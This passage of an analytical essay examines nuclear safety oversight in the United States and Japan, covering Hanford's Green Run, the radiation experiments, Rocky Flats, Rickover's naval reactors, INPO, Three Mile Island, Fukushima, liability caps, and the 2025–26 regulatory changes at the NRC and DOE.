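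Companies ran the plants under contract. Du Pont operated Hanford, the wartime plutonium complex in Washington state, for a one-dollar fee and a government promise to cover its losses. Later contractors earned more but were almost as well protected. At the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, according to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*, the government reimbursed the contractor's costs, added a profit based on subjective performance ratings and protected it from most financial risks. From 1957, a federal law let the government pay the public's claims after a nuclear accident at a contractor's site, even if the contractor had been grossly negligent.

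These contractors had different incentives from the private owner in Hart and colleagues' model, who cuts costs because he keeps the savings. A company whose costs are reimbursed gains little by skimping on maintenance, but it also loses little by causing harm. Its behaviour therefore depends on what officials reward, which in the Cold War was mainly output.

The AEC took its protective duty seriously at first. Between 1944 and 1947, Hanford had released nearly 685,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland and can cause cancer. The *ACHRE Report*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, reports that AEC advisers then concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". It also describes how Hanford let its fuel cool longer before dissolving it and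 fitted scrubbers to clean the exhaust gas. By 1949 its daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak.

### The deliberate release at Hanford

The US Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. In late 1948 and early 1949 it practised at Hanford, but its aircraft couldn't detect the plant from more than two miles away because the new controls worked so well. The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, made the task more urgent. On 25 October 1949 the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which by then ran Hanford, agreed to release extra radioactive gas on purpose.

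The Green Run was named for its "green" fuel, which Hanford dissolved after 16 days of cooling instead of the usual 90 to 100. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a quarter of it was left after 16 days, compared with at most about 1 part in 2,400 after the usual cooling time. The fuel therefore held at least 600 times as much iodine-131 as usual. The operators also left off the scrubbers, which normally caught about 90% of the iodine.

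In the early hours of 3 December, Hanford released about 8,000 curies of iodine through a stack. This was little more than 1% of what it had released in 1944–47, but almost certainly more than on any other day. The weather was unsuitable for the test, but Jack Healy, a radiation safety scientist at the plant, decided to go ahead. The plume hung over the area for several days. Some readings on vegetation reached 400 times the limit then thought safe for livestock, and some animals' thyroids had about 80 times the permitted level. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, reported a "negligible" risk to personnel, but added that his safety staff "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests".

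The Advisory Committee thought the effects on public health were quite limited. That was partly luck, since nobody in 1949 knew that people, especially children, would take in most of the iodine by drinking milk from cows on contaminated pasture. The intelligence benefit also seems to have been small. A 1952 AEC report on detecting foreign nuclear programmes mentioned the Green Run only in a list of uses of a certain instrument.

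People downwind didn't know about the release, and those who could have stopped it had approved it. It stayed secret until 1986, and the government admitted its purpose only in 1993, according to Goodman, a physicist who studied such releases. The government had a good reason to hide the purpose, because the Soviet Union could have disguised its plants. It is less clear that the government had to hide the danger. A warning would have let people stay indoors or change what they ate, though the Advisory Committee said it couldn't judge whether officials could have given one without revealing too much.

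Some of Hanford's other secrets had more to do with public relations. In 1946 a biologist from the plant visited farms posing as an Agriculture Department scientist and secretly measured iodine in the animals' thyroids while his escorts distracted the farmers. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to fishing. Hanford published no figures on contaminated fish for many years, partly to protect its image and partly because the figures might have revealed how much plutonium it made.

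### Experiments on people

*American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), a report by the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, described "frequent and systematic use of human subjects" in radiation experiments. The government did little about it until newspaper reports in 1993 named some of the people involved. President Clinton then appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, whose staff collected hundreds of thousands of pages of records.

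The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* covers nearly 4,000 government-sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses of radioactive tracers that probably harmed nobody. But from 1945 to 1947, doctors working with the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, so that they could set exposure limits for plant workers. With one exception, the records suggest that nobody told the patients they were part of an experiment that couldn't help them. The Atomic Energy Commission's general manager wrote in 1947 that such research required a patient's consent, but the Committee found little sign that the agency enforced this rule.

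The AEC also classified information about these experiments for reasons unrelated to national security. In April 1947 an AEC official, Colonel O. G. Haywood, instructed staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The Committee found that the government kept information secret partly to avoid embarrassment and legal liability. This kind of secrecy defeats most outside checks, because people who don't know they have been harmed can't sue, complain to a legislator or talk to a reporter.

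The Army's tests of radiological weapons show how a safety panel can fail to provide an independent check. Between 1949 and 1952 the Army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over the Utah desert in 65 tests. It appointed a panel of outside experts to advise on safety, but the chairman, Joseph Hamilton, strongly advocated the weapons. Hamilton worried that prospectors with Geiger counters would find the site, chiefly because publicity would damage the programme. He later proposed announcing the tests, but officials refused, and the public heard almost nothing about them until 1993. The panel raised some valid concerns, such as radioactive dust, and the Advisory Committee thought the panel had mostly behaved responsibly.

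AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the Committee's overall view that radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the later failures to be honest with the public. At Hanford, for example, federally funded scientists were studying thyroid disease among people who had lived downwind as children. Many residents had already decided not to believe them, so even an accurate and reassuring result might have convinced few people.

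### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, 16 miles northwest of Denver, made the plutonium parts that trigger nuclear weapons. Dow Chemical ran it until 1975 and Rockwell International until 1989. Plutonium can catch fire in air, so workers handled it through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets called gloveboxes. In 1957 a glovebox fire contaminated a building and did about $818,600 of damage. In 1969 a second glovebox fire became the costliest industrial accident in the United States up to that time. The clean-up took about two years and involved some 600 workers. It was only after this second fire that the plant installed sprinklers and more firewalls, and required all plutonium work to be done in gas that doesn't support burning.

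In 1959 staff at Rocky Flats also discovered that drums of radioactive waste were leaking into an open field. By 1967 more than 3,500 drums stood there, and wind was spreading the contaminated soil. The plant didn't admit the leak until 1970, by which time the contamination had reached the Denver area. Throughout this period the plant won safety awards, and in 1961 the National Safety Council honoured it for 14.9 million working hours without a disabling injury. As at BP's refinery, injury statistics were a poor guide to the risks from the most dangerous material on the site.

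Outsiders found some of what the operator had missed. In 1973 Colorado's health department discovered tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in a reservoir that supplied the town of Broomfield. In 1986 the Department of Energy signed an agreement that gave the state and the EPA a legal basis to regulate mixed radioactive and hazardous waste at the plant, which outside regulators had lacked for more than thirty years.

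On 6 June 1989 about 80 armed FBI and EPA agents entered the Rocky Flats weapons plant with a search warrant and stayed for almost three weeks. They seized 135 boxes of records, and investigators took another 49 from the Department of Energy's offices in Albuquerque, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*. The department suspended plutonium work later that year, and the plant never made weapons parts again.

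A grand jury heard more than 110 witnesses. It voted to indict Rockwell, five of its employees and three Department of Energy employees, according to *A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado*. Prosecutors instead made a deal with Rockwell, which pleaded guilty in March 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The investigation had covered illegal discharges into two streams that fed the water supplies of four cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$20-Million Fine, Plea Deal Reported on Nuclear Weapons Plant Wastes*.

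The jurors were so unhappy with this outcome that they wrote their own report, Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), which accused the department and its contractors of an "on-going criminal enterprise". That accusation never went to trial. A congressional subcommittee also thought prosecutors had settled too quickly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. The Justice Department conceded that the case "was not handled perfectly" but denied any institutional failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats A-Plant*. The settlement penalized the company but not the officials who had supervised it.

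The clean-up cost far more than the fine. An early estimate was more than $36 billion over 65 years. In 1995 a new contractor, Kaiser-Hill, offered to finish by 2010 for $7.3 billion, and a contract signed in 2000 set a target of nearly $4 billion and completion by the end of 2006. Rockwell's fine was less than 0.5% of the 2000 target. The site reached regulatory closure in 2006, according to *Rocky Flats Plant*. Under the 1995 contract, 85% of Kaiser-Hill's fee depended on measurable results. Such contracts suit demolition, where results are easy to check, better than running a plutonium plant carefully.

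### Why organisations have accidents

These failures may have been avoidable, or any organisation that handles such technology may eventually have a serious accident. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using military records of near-accidents with nuclear weapons.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his normal accidents theory that serious accidents are bound to happen in a system whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and where trouble spreads too fast for anyone to intervene. Backup devices may not help, because they make the system more complicated. High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which had few accidents despite dangerous work. The researchers credited leaders who put safety first,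 spare equipment and staff, constant training, junior staff with the authority to act, and a habit of learning from mistakes.

Sagan found many cases that fit Perrow's theory. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, where someone had wired it wrongly, it sent pilots running to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

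In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling to monitor an American early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a technical fault from a Soviet attack. If it had hit the radar station, it could have caused the kind of false alarm it was there to prevent.

Sagan concluded that the evidence supported normal accidents theory more strongly, even though no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. He also found that military units often had reasons to play down near-accidents or hide them from their superiors, which made it hard to learn from them. The Berkeley researchers objected that they had described how some organisations stay safe and had never claimed that every organisation could. The objection is fair, and somebody did stop the planes at Volk Field, but Sagan's cases show that a long period without catastrophe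 can depend heavily on luck.

The two glovebox fires at Rocky Flats look more like a failure to learn than an unforeseeable chain of events. The first fire had shown the danger, and the precautions the plant adopted after the second were fairly ordinary.

### Rickover's naval reactors

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, led the development of nuclear submarines from the late 1940s and ran the reactor programme until 1982. He held posts in the Navy and the AEC at the same time, so one office controlled both the ships' engines and the civilian research behind them. The law still gives that office responsibility for every stage from research to final disposal, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*. If a valve fails, the same office is responsible for both its design and its maintenance. At Texas City in 1947, by contrast, Army headquarters and its plant commanders each treated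 the fertiliser's temperature as someone else's decision.

Directors also stay long enough to deal with the consequences of their decisions. Rickover's successors have normally served eight years, and the programme has had only eight directors in more than 75 years. By contrast, the government's field office at Rocky Flats had seven managers between 1969 and 1989.

Rickover personally interviewed officers who wanted to join and rejected many of them. Recruits spent months in classrooms and then months operating a real reactor on land before going to sea. Crews then faced repeated examinations, and a crew that failed could lose permission to run its reactor. Rickover kept his own representatives in shipyards and laboratories, where they reported directly to him and could halt work. After a civilian reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979, he explained his methods to Congress.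 The outline of *1979 Rickover Testimony (5/24/1979) on Safety Philosophy* (Rickover, 1979) includes technical competence, responsibility, conservative design and "facing the facts".

The programme has operated 273 reactors for more than 7,700 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), according to DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*. At the end of 2025 the fleet had 69 nuclear submarines and 12 nuclear aircraft carriers, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2026).

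General Electric ran Hanford at the time of the Green Run, and it also ran the Knolls laboratory in New York, which designed reactors for Rickover. The choice of contractor therefore doesn't explain the difference between the programmes. Rickover's engineers knew enough to challenge the company, and he had the authority to overrule it.

The Navy also had stronger reasons to be careful. Sailors sleep close to the reactor, and the ships need permission to enter harbours. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) says its ships are welcome in more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies, but one serious leak could change that. A weapons plant could meet its production target while contaminating people without their knowledge. In terms of the prison model, the Navy would bear much more of the harm from its own carelessness.

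Military discipline and state ownership were not enough by themselves to keep naval reactors safe. The Soviet navy had both, and its submarines had several fatal reactor accidents, including a coolant failure on K-19 in 1961 and an explosion during the refuelling of K-431 in 1985.

### What outsiders cannot check

Almost all the figures on American naval reactors come from the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program itself. The designs are secret, and neither the civilian nuclear regulator nor the board that Congress set up for weapons plants has authority over the reactors. The programme's *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (2026) has chapters on audits, abnormal occurrences and injury claims, but the programme decides what goes into them.

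Some outside evidence supports the programme's account. Congress's auditors examined its sites on land in 1991 and judged their safety practices adequate. Other governments can test the water in their own harbours. The Air Force's work on detecting distant nuclear tests showed that a large release of radioactivity would be difficult to hide for decades, though a near-accident inside a submarine would be much easier to hide.

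Known lapses suggest that the system is good but imperfect. In 2007 the Navy removed the captain of the submarine USS Hampton after sailors skipped checks on the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. In 2014 the Navy discovered that sailors at a training site in South Carolina had been cheating on reactor examinations for years. It disclosed both cases itself, but outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases it missed or did not disclose.

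Even if the record is completely accurate, 7,700 reactor-years without a reactor accident rule out only a yearly risk above about 1 in 2,600 per reactor, at the usual 95% confidence level. With roughly 100 reactors running, a risk just below that limit would mean an accident about every 26 years on average. Naval reactors are also much smaller than those in power stations, so their record can't be applied directly to civilian plants.

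The Navy also lost two nuclear submarines, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, with a total of 228 people aboard. It doesn't blame reactor accidents for either loss. But Thresher's reactor probably shut down during the emergency, and procedures meant to protect the reactor made it slow to restart, which may have deprived the crew of their last chance to surface. The Navy later changed those procedures.

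### The board that Congress created in 1988

By the 1980s reporters were describing polluted land and water around the weapons plants, and Congress investigated. In 1988 it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which has five seats for nuclear safety experts. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party, according to the DNFSB.

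The Board can investigate, and the law entitles it to prompt access to any facilities, staff and information it considers necessary. It can then make public recommendations, which the Energy Secretary must answer publicly. But it can't fine anyone, and the Secretary may reject its advice, as the Secretary did with a 2019 recommendation on the tritium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. Because the Board can't make an operator stop, it is weaker than a true overseer. Its influence depends on access and publicity, and by 2026 it had lost much of both.

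According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the Board lost the quorum it needs for formal decisions when it fell to two members in January 2025. Its acting chairman left in October, which made Patricia Lee the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Congress had made such gaps more likely. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* notes that the defence authorisation act for the 2020 fiscal year stopped members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms expired.

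Access then got worse. In January 2026 Lee told Congress that the department had not formally refused any request but was slow to respond. The DNFSB (2026) described five months of failed attempts to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory for nuclear weapons experiments. Meanwhile, the department's weapons agency conditionally exempted the laboratory from fire safety requirements, although its own experts had found no technical justification.

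By July the department had explicitly refused eight requests. The DNFSB (2026) called its access problems the most significant in its history. It could not review electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. It also lacked drafts of many safety rules that the department was rewriting while increasing production. Officials replied that some of the documents were internal or concerned decisions not yet made, and that some of the meetings mostly covered facilities outside the Board's remit. The Board's remit is limited, but the law lets the Board, not the department, decide what information it needs.

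The public also lost access to the weekly reports of the Board's inspectors. The Board said it had stopped posting them while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive information (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*). The dispute over the Nevada weapons site was still going on in late November, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

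Board staff continued to find hazards. A September staff report described two narrowly avoided accidents in August at the department's underground waste store in New Mexico (ExchangeMonitor, 2026, *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says*). In June, a glovebox caught fire in the plutonium building at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in the same state. The Board counted it as the fourth preventable glovebox fire there since 2023 (Horwath, 2026, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). Most of the building's gloveboxes still lacked the automatic fire suppression that the rules require.

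## Commercial nuclear power in the United States and Japan

Companies own most commercial reactors in the United States, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, has had the power to shut them down since 1975. Companies also owned Japan's commercial reactors, but until 2012 their regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Serious accidents occurred at private plants in the United States in 1979 and in Japan in 2011.

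### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the second reactor of Metropolitan Edison's Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down but still needed cooling. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

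President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. It concluded that, without human failures, the accident "would have been a minor incident". It found problems with the operators, Metropolitan Edison's managers and the NRC. The company's training met the NRC's standards, but the commission thought those standards "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*. The NRC proposed a fine of $155,000, the most the law allowed. The clean-up eventually cost about $1 billion.

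The same kind of valve had already stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it still had not done so 13 months later, when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC also put problems off by labelling a hazard that affected several plants "generic", after which it could license each plant without solving it.

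Congress had created the NRC to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but one of the agency's commissioners thought it was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The President's Commission agreed that the agency was preoccupied with licensing at the expense of safety.

### How the industry inspects itself

The Kemeny Commission also wanted the industry to set and enforce its own standards. By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory organisation in Atlanta. Its first president had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its early staff had served in Rickover's nuclear navy.

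Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant for two weeks. Some are INPO staff and others run reactors elsewhere. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work and compare what they see with the industry's best practice, a higher standard than the NRC's legal minimum. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

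INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but at an annual meeting its president shows chief executives how every company has done. An executive with a poor rating has to face colleagues who know that an accident at his plant could ruin them too. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when setting premiums. NRC staff can read the evaluations, so a company that ignores INPO risks trouble with an agency that can close its reactors.

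*Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, gives the standard account of why this worked. Rees conducted well over one hundred interviews and described "appalling" safety practices before 1979. After Three Mile Island, executives realised that the public and politicians would judge all of them by the worst plant. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation, in which members of an industry hold one another to shared standards. The chemical industry had a similar motive after Bhopal, but its Responsible Care programme lacked this kind of inspection and backing.

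Most of the utilities were also regional monopolies, so unlike companies in most industries, they could tell each other about their mistakes without helping a competitor. This matters for later proposals to create an INPO for AI companies, which compete with each other.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested whether INPO could discipline a member that didn't respond to pressure. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems "longstanding", according to *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the agency recorded no violation. That December, INPO found that the plant had declined further.

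In March 1987 the NRC confirmed allegations that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) told Congress that this had gone on for some time and that supervisors and managers knew. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that on at least two occasions three of the four people running the plant had been asleep at once. On 31 March the agency ordered both reactors shut because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run them safely.

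INPO acted more forcefully after the shutdown. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, wrote to Philadelphia Electric about its "serious performance problems" and called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's president, John Austin, had to pass the letter to the NRC. Austin (1988) told the agency that the letter contained "no new substantive issues", which was true in that INPO had been complaining for years. Austin and the company's chairman left their posts that year.

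The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. The shutdown had cost about $250 million, including modifications, replacement power and the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history. The company had replaced the control-room operators' high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. Of the 39 operators, 24 had worked there before the shutdown, and the company had retrained them all.

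INPO recognised the decline more than two years before the NRC acted, but it couldn't shut the plant down, and its private warnings didn't change the management. Its later letter had more influence because the reactors were already shut down and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. The case supports Rees's view that peers can diagnose a bad operator early, but also shows how much they depend on a regulator's power.

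GAO counted five operating plants that the NRC had shut down over 25 years. The decisions looked inconsistent to GAO because other plants with similar problems had stayed open.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors improved after 1980. That year they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have made by running at full power all year. The figure rose to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

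It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to this improvement. Every American operator joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry. Over the same years, the NRC tightened its rules on training and control rooms, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. The reactor sales that Hausman studied also gave many owners a stronger reason to avoid shutdowns. Any of these changes could have improved the figures without INPO.

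The secrecy of the ratings makes the problem worse, because researchers without access can't check whether poor ratings predicted later trouble or whether plants improved fastest after receiving one. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports from a campaign group that had requested them. INPO's supporters reasonably argue that workers may speak more openly if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But the secrecy also prevents residents near a plant from knowing whether the industry considers it one of the worst.

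INPO and the NRC have also both missed the same serious hazards. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the high-pressure water. Neither INPO's evaluations nor the NRC's inspections had caught it. The NRC had let the plant's owner postpone an inspection by several weeks, and the NRC's inspector general later found that the cost to the company had influenced that decision.

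INPO probably made reactors safer, though nobody can say by how much. Its inspectors found real problems, and the chief executives had strong reasons to act on them.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The radiation has killed few people, if any, but more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture have been linked to the hardships of evacuation and displacement.

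In July 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulating nuclear power and promoting it, and the industry usually knew more about reactors than they did.

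TEPCO had deceived this regulator before. In 2002 it admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years, including records of cracks in reactor parts. A former General Electric inspector had reported the falsification in 2000. The regulator gave his name to TEPCO and took two years to make the matter public. TEPCO's president resigned and the company temporarily shut all 17 of its reactors, but the regulator stayed in the same ministry.

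The company also had warnings about tsunamis:

- In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast.
- By 2006 TEPCO and the regulator knew that a tsunami reaching the plant's ground level could cut off all its power.
- In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, while the main buildings stood only about 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences.
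- TEPCO gave the regulator this estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC required emergency equipment to keep reactors cool if they lost power. American officials had also told the Japanese regulator about this equipment, but the Diet commission found that the regulator hadn't passed the information on to the operators. Japan relied largely on voluntary measures by the operators for accidents worse than a plant was designed to withstand.

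ProPublica quotes Kathryn Huff, who ran the US Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, as saying that regulatory capture "led directly to Fukushima". TEPCO's own decisions mattered too. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's centre than Fukushima and had the same regulator, but its owner, another private company, had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. When the regulator is weak, the safety of people living near a plant depends on how careful its owner is.

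In 2012 Japan moved nuclear regulation to a new agency outside the ministry. In 2021 the agency barred TEPCO from running its largest plant because of security failures, including a worker's use of a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. The ban lasted until December 2023.

### Who pays for an accident

American law limits what reactor owners must pay the public after an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each large plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, every owner contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. With 96 reactors, the insurance and contributions total a little over $16 billion. Beyond that, the owners owe nothing and Congress has to decide what to do. In 2024 Congress extended the law to the end of 2065.

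Critics call this a subsidy that weakens the incentive to be careful. The Japanese government's estimate of Fukushima's cost has passed ¥23 trillion, or roughly $160 billion. If an American reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that large, the expected damage above the cap, which the owner has no financial reason to prevent, would be about $14 million a year.

Defenders of the cap reply that victims get a guaranteed pool of money and, after the worst accidents, don't have to prove negligence. Even without the cap, many owners would go bankrupt before paying $160 billion. Owners also face large losses that the law doesn't cap. Peach Bottom's owners lost about 200 times as much from the shutdown as from the fine, and an owner whose reactor melts down loses the plant.

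Japan provides some evidence for defenders of the American cap on nuclear liability. Japanese law made TEPCO's liability unlimited but required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security, about 0.5% of the expected cost of the Fukushima accident. Despite its unlimited liability, TEPCO neglected the tsunami risk, and after the accident the government rescued the company and took a controlling stake. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13 trillion, far more than they had, and a higher court reversed the order in 2025. Removing the American cap would probably achieve little unless owners also had to hold much more insurance or capital.

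The shared fund may help INPO by giving owners a financial stake in safety at each other's reactors. With the same 1 in 10,000 risk at each of the 96 reactors, an owner of one reactor would contribute an average of about $1.6 million a year for accidents at other reactors, and only about $17,000 for accidents at its own. But because all owners contribute equally, a careful owner gets no discount, which was Dubin and Rothwell's objection.

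### The NRC since May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) rules. According to the order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC for the decline, saying it charged applicants by the hour and tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the dangers of other energy sources.

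The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, required staff cuts and made "facilitating nuclear power" part of its mission. It partly followed a bipartisan 2024 law in which Congress told the agency not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. But the order also pushes the NRC back towards the excessive focus on licensing that the Kemeny Commission criticised in 1979.

Some of the complaints about the old rules are fair. Supporters told ProPublica that requirements for tall fences make little sense for a reactor buried underground. It is less clear whether the NRC was the main obstacle, because large reactors are also very expensive and hard to finance. In opening remarks published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), a senator cited the reactor company TerraPower as evidence that capable applicants could get through licensing smoothly.

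The dispute over the NRC's independence is more serious. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had defended that independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reported that the White House also began to review the agency's draft rules. The White House says that presidents can fire any commissioner and that the review applies to all agencies. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Congress that the agency was not under attack. By May 2026 it again had all five commissioners, two of them Democrats.

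By September 2026 the rewrite covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from two senior Democrats published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). One proposal would drop the rule requiring operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This rule often keeps exposure well below the legal limit, but Huff and others think regulators have sometimes applied it too strictly. Nieh said dropping it would remove ambiguity and that the dose limits would stay the same (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). However, the Democrats' letter describes provisions that would let operators average workers' doses over several years and, in certain circumstances, request higher limits for the public.

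In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent safety advisers to new designs and other important safety questions. The advisers' chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The narrower scope may save time on routine applications, but someone now has to decide in advance which ones are routine.

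### Private test reactors under the Energy Department

A separate order in May 2025 directed the Department of Energy to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the aim of having them running by 4 July 2026. Private companies would build them without needing an NRC licence, and the NRC's role was only to advise. The department had long regulated its own research and weapons reactors, and it now extended that authority to private ones, including some outside its laboratories.

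Department officials rewrote the safety rules for these reactors and shared them with the companies but not the public. Brumfiel (2026) obtained more than a dozen of the new orders and revealed them in January in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*. The new orders were about 750 pages shorter than the old ones, a cut of roughly two-thirds.

| Subject | Earlier rules | Rules for the test reactors |
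|---|---|---|
| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |
| Radiation doses | Below the limit whenever reasonably achievable | No ALARA requirement |
| Critical safety systems | A designated engineer for each | No such requirement |
| Radioactive discharges into public sewers | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Protecting water supplies | "Best available technology" | No such requirement |

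The department published the orders in February, a month after Brumfiel's report, and told NPR so when it answered NPR's freedom-of-information request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). Brumfiel had also obtained an unpublished memo about "Concierge Teams" that help each company move its application through quickly. Their members report directly to the Energy Secretary, who could use them to pressure the safety reviewers.

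The department said it had cut unnecessary rules without compromising safety and had shared early copies with companies as part of an "iterative effort". But the copies Brumfiel saw were marked "Approved". The department showed the rules to ten companies and later published them without any apparent harm to security, so the initial secrecy is hard to defend.

The case for the reactors themselves is stronger. Engineers learn things from a working reactor that they can't learn from a design, and these reactors are small. Valar Atomics ran its reactor at tens of kilowatts of heat in June, whereas a large power reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts. Nick Touran, an engineer at a company outside the programme, said that after four decades of talk it was much better to build small reactors and find out whether they had a market (NPR, *Red, white and glowing blue*, 2026). Edwin Lyman of the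 Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the race an exercise in public relations.

The companies met the deadline. Antares Nuclear achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, on 4 June and Valar on 18 June. The Department of Energy (2026) celebrated a fourth such reactor in early July, and Oklo had started another by August, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). A few weeks of operation at very low power provide almost no evidence about the risk of a commercial version. The department that wrote the rules and approved the designs also promotes nuclear power, a combination of roles that Japan abandoned after Fukushima.

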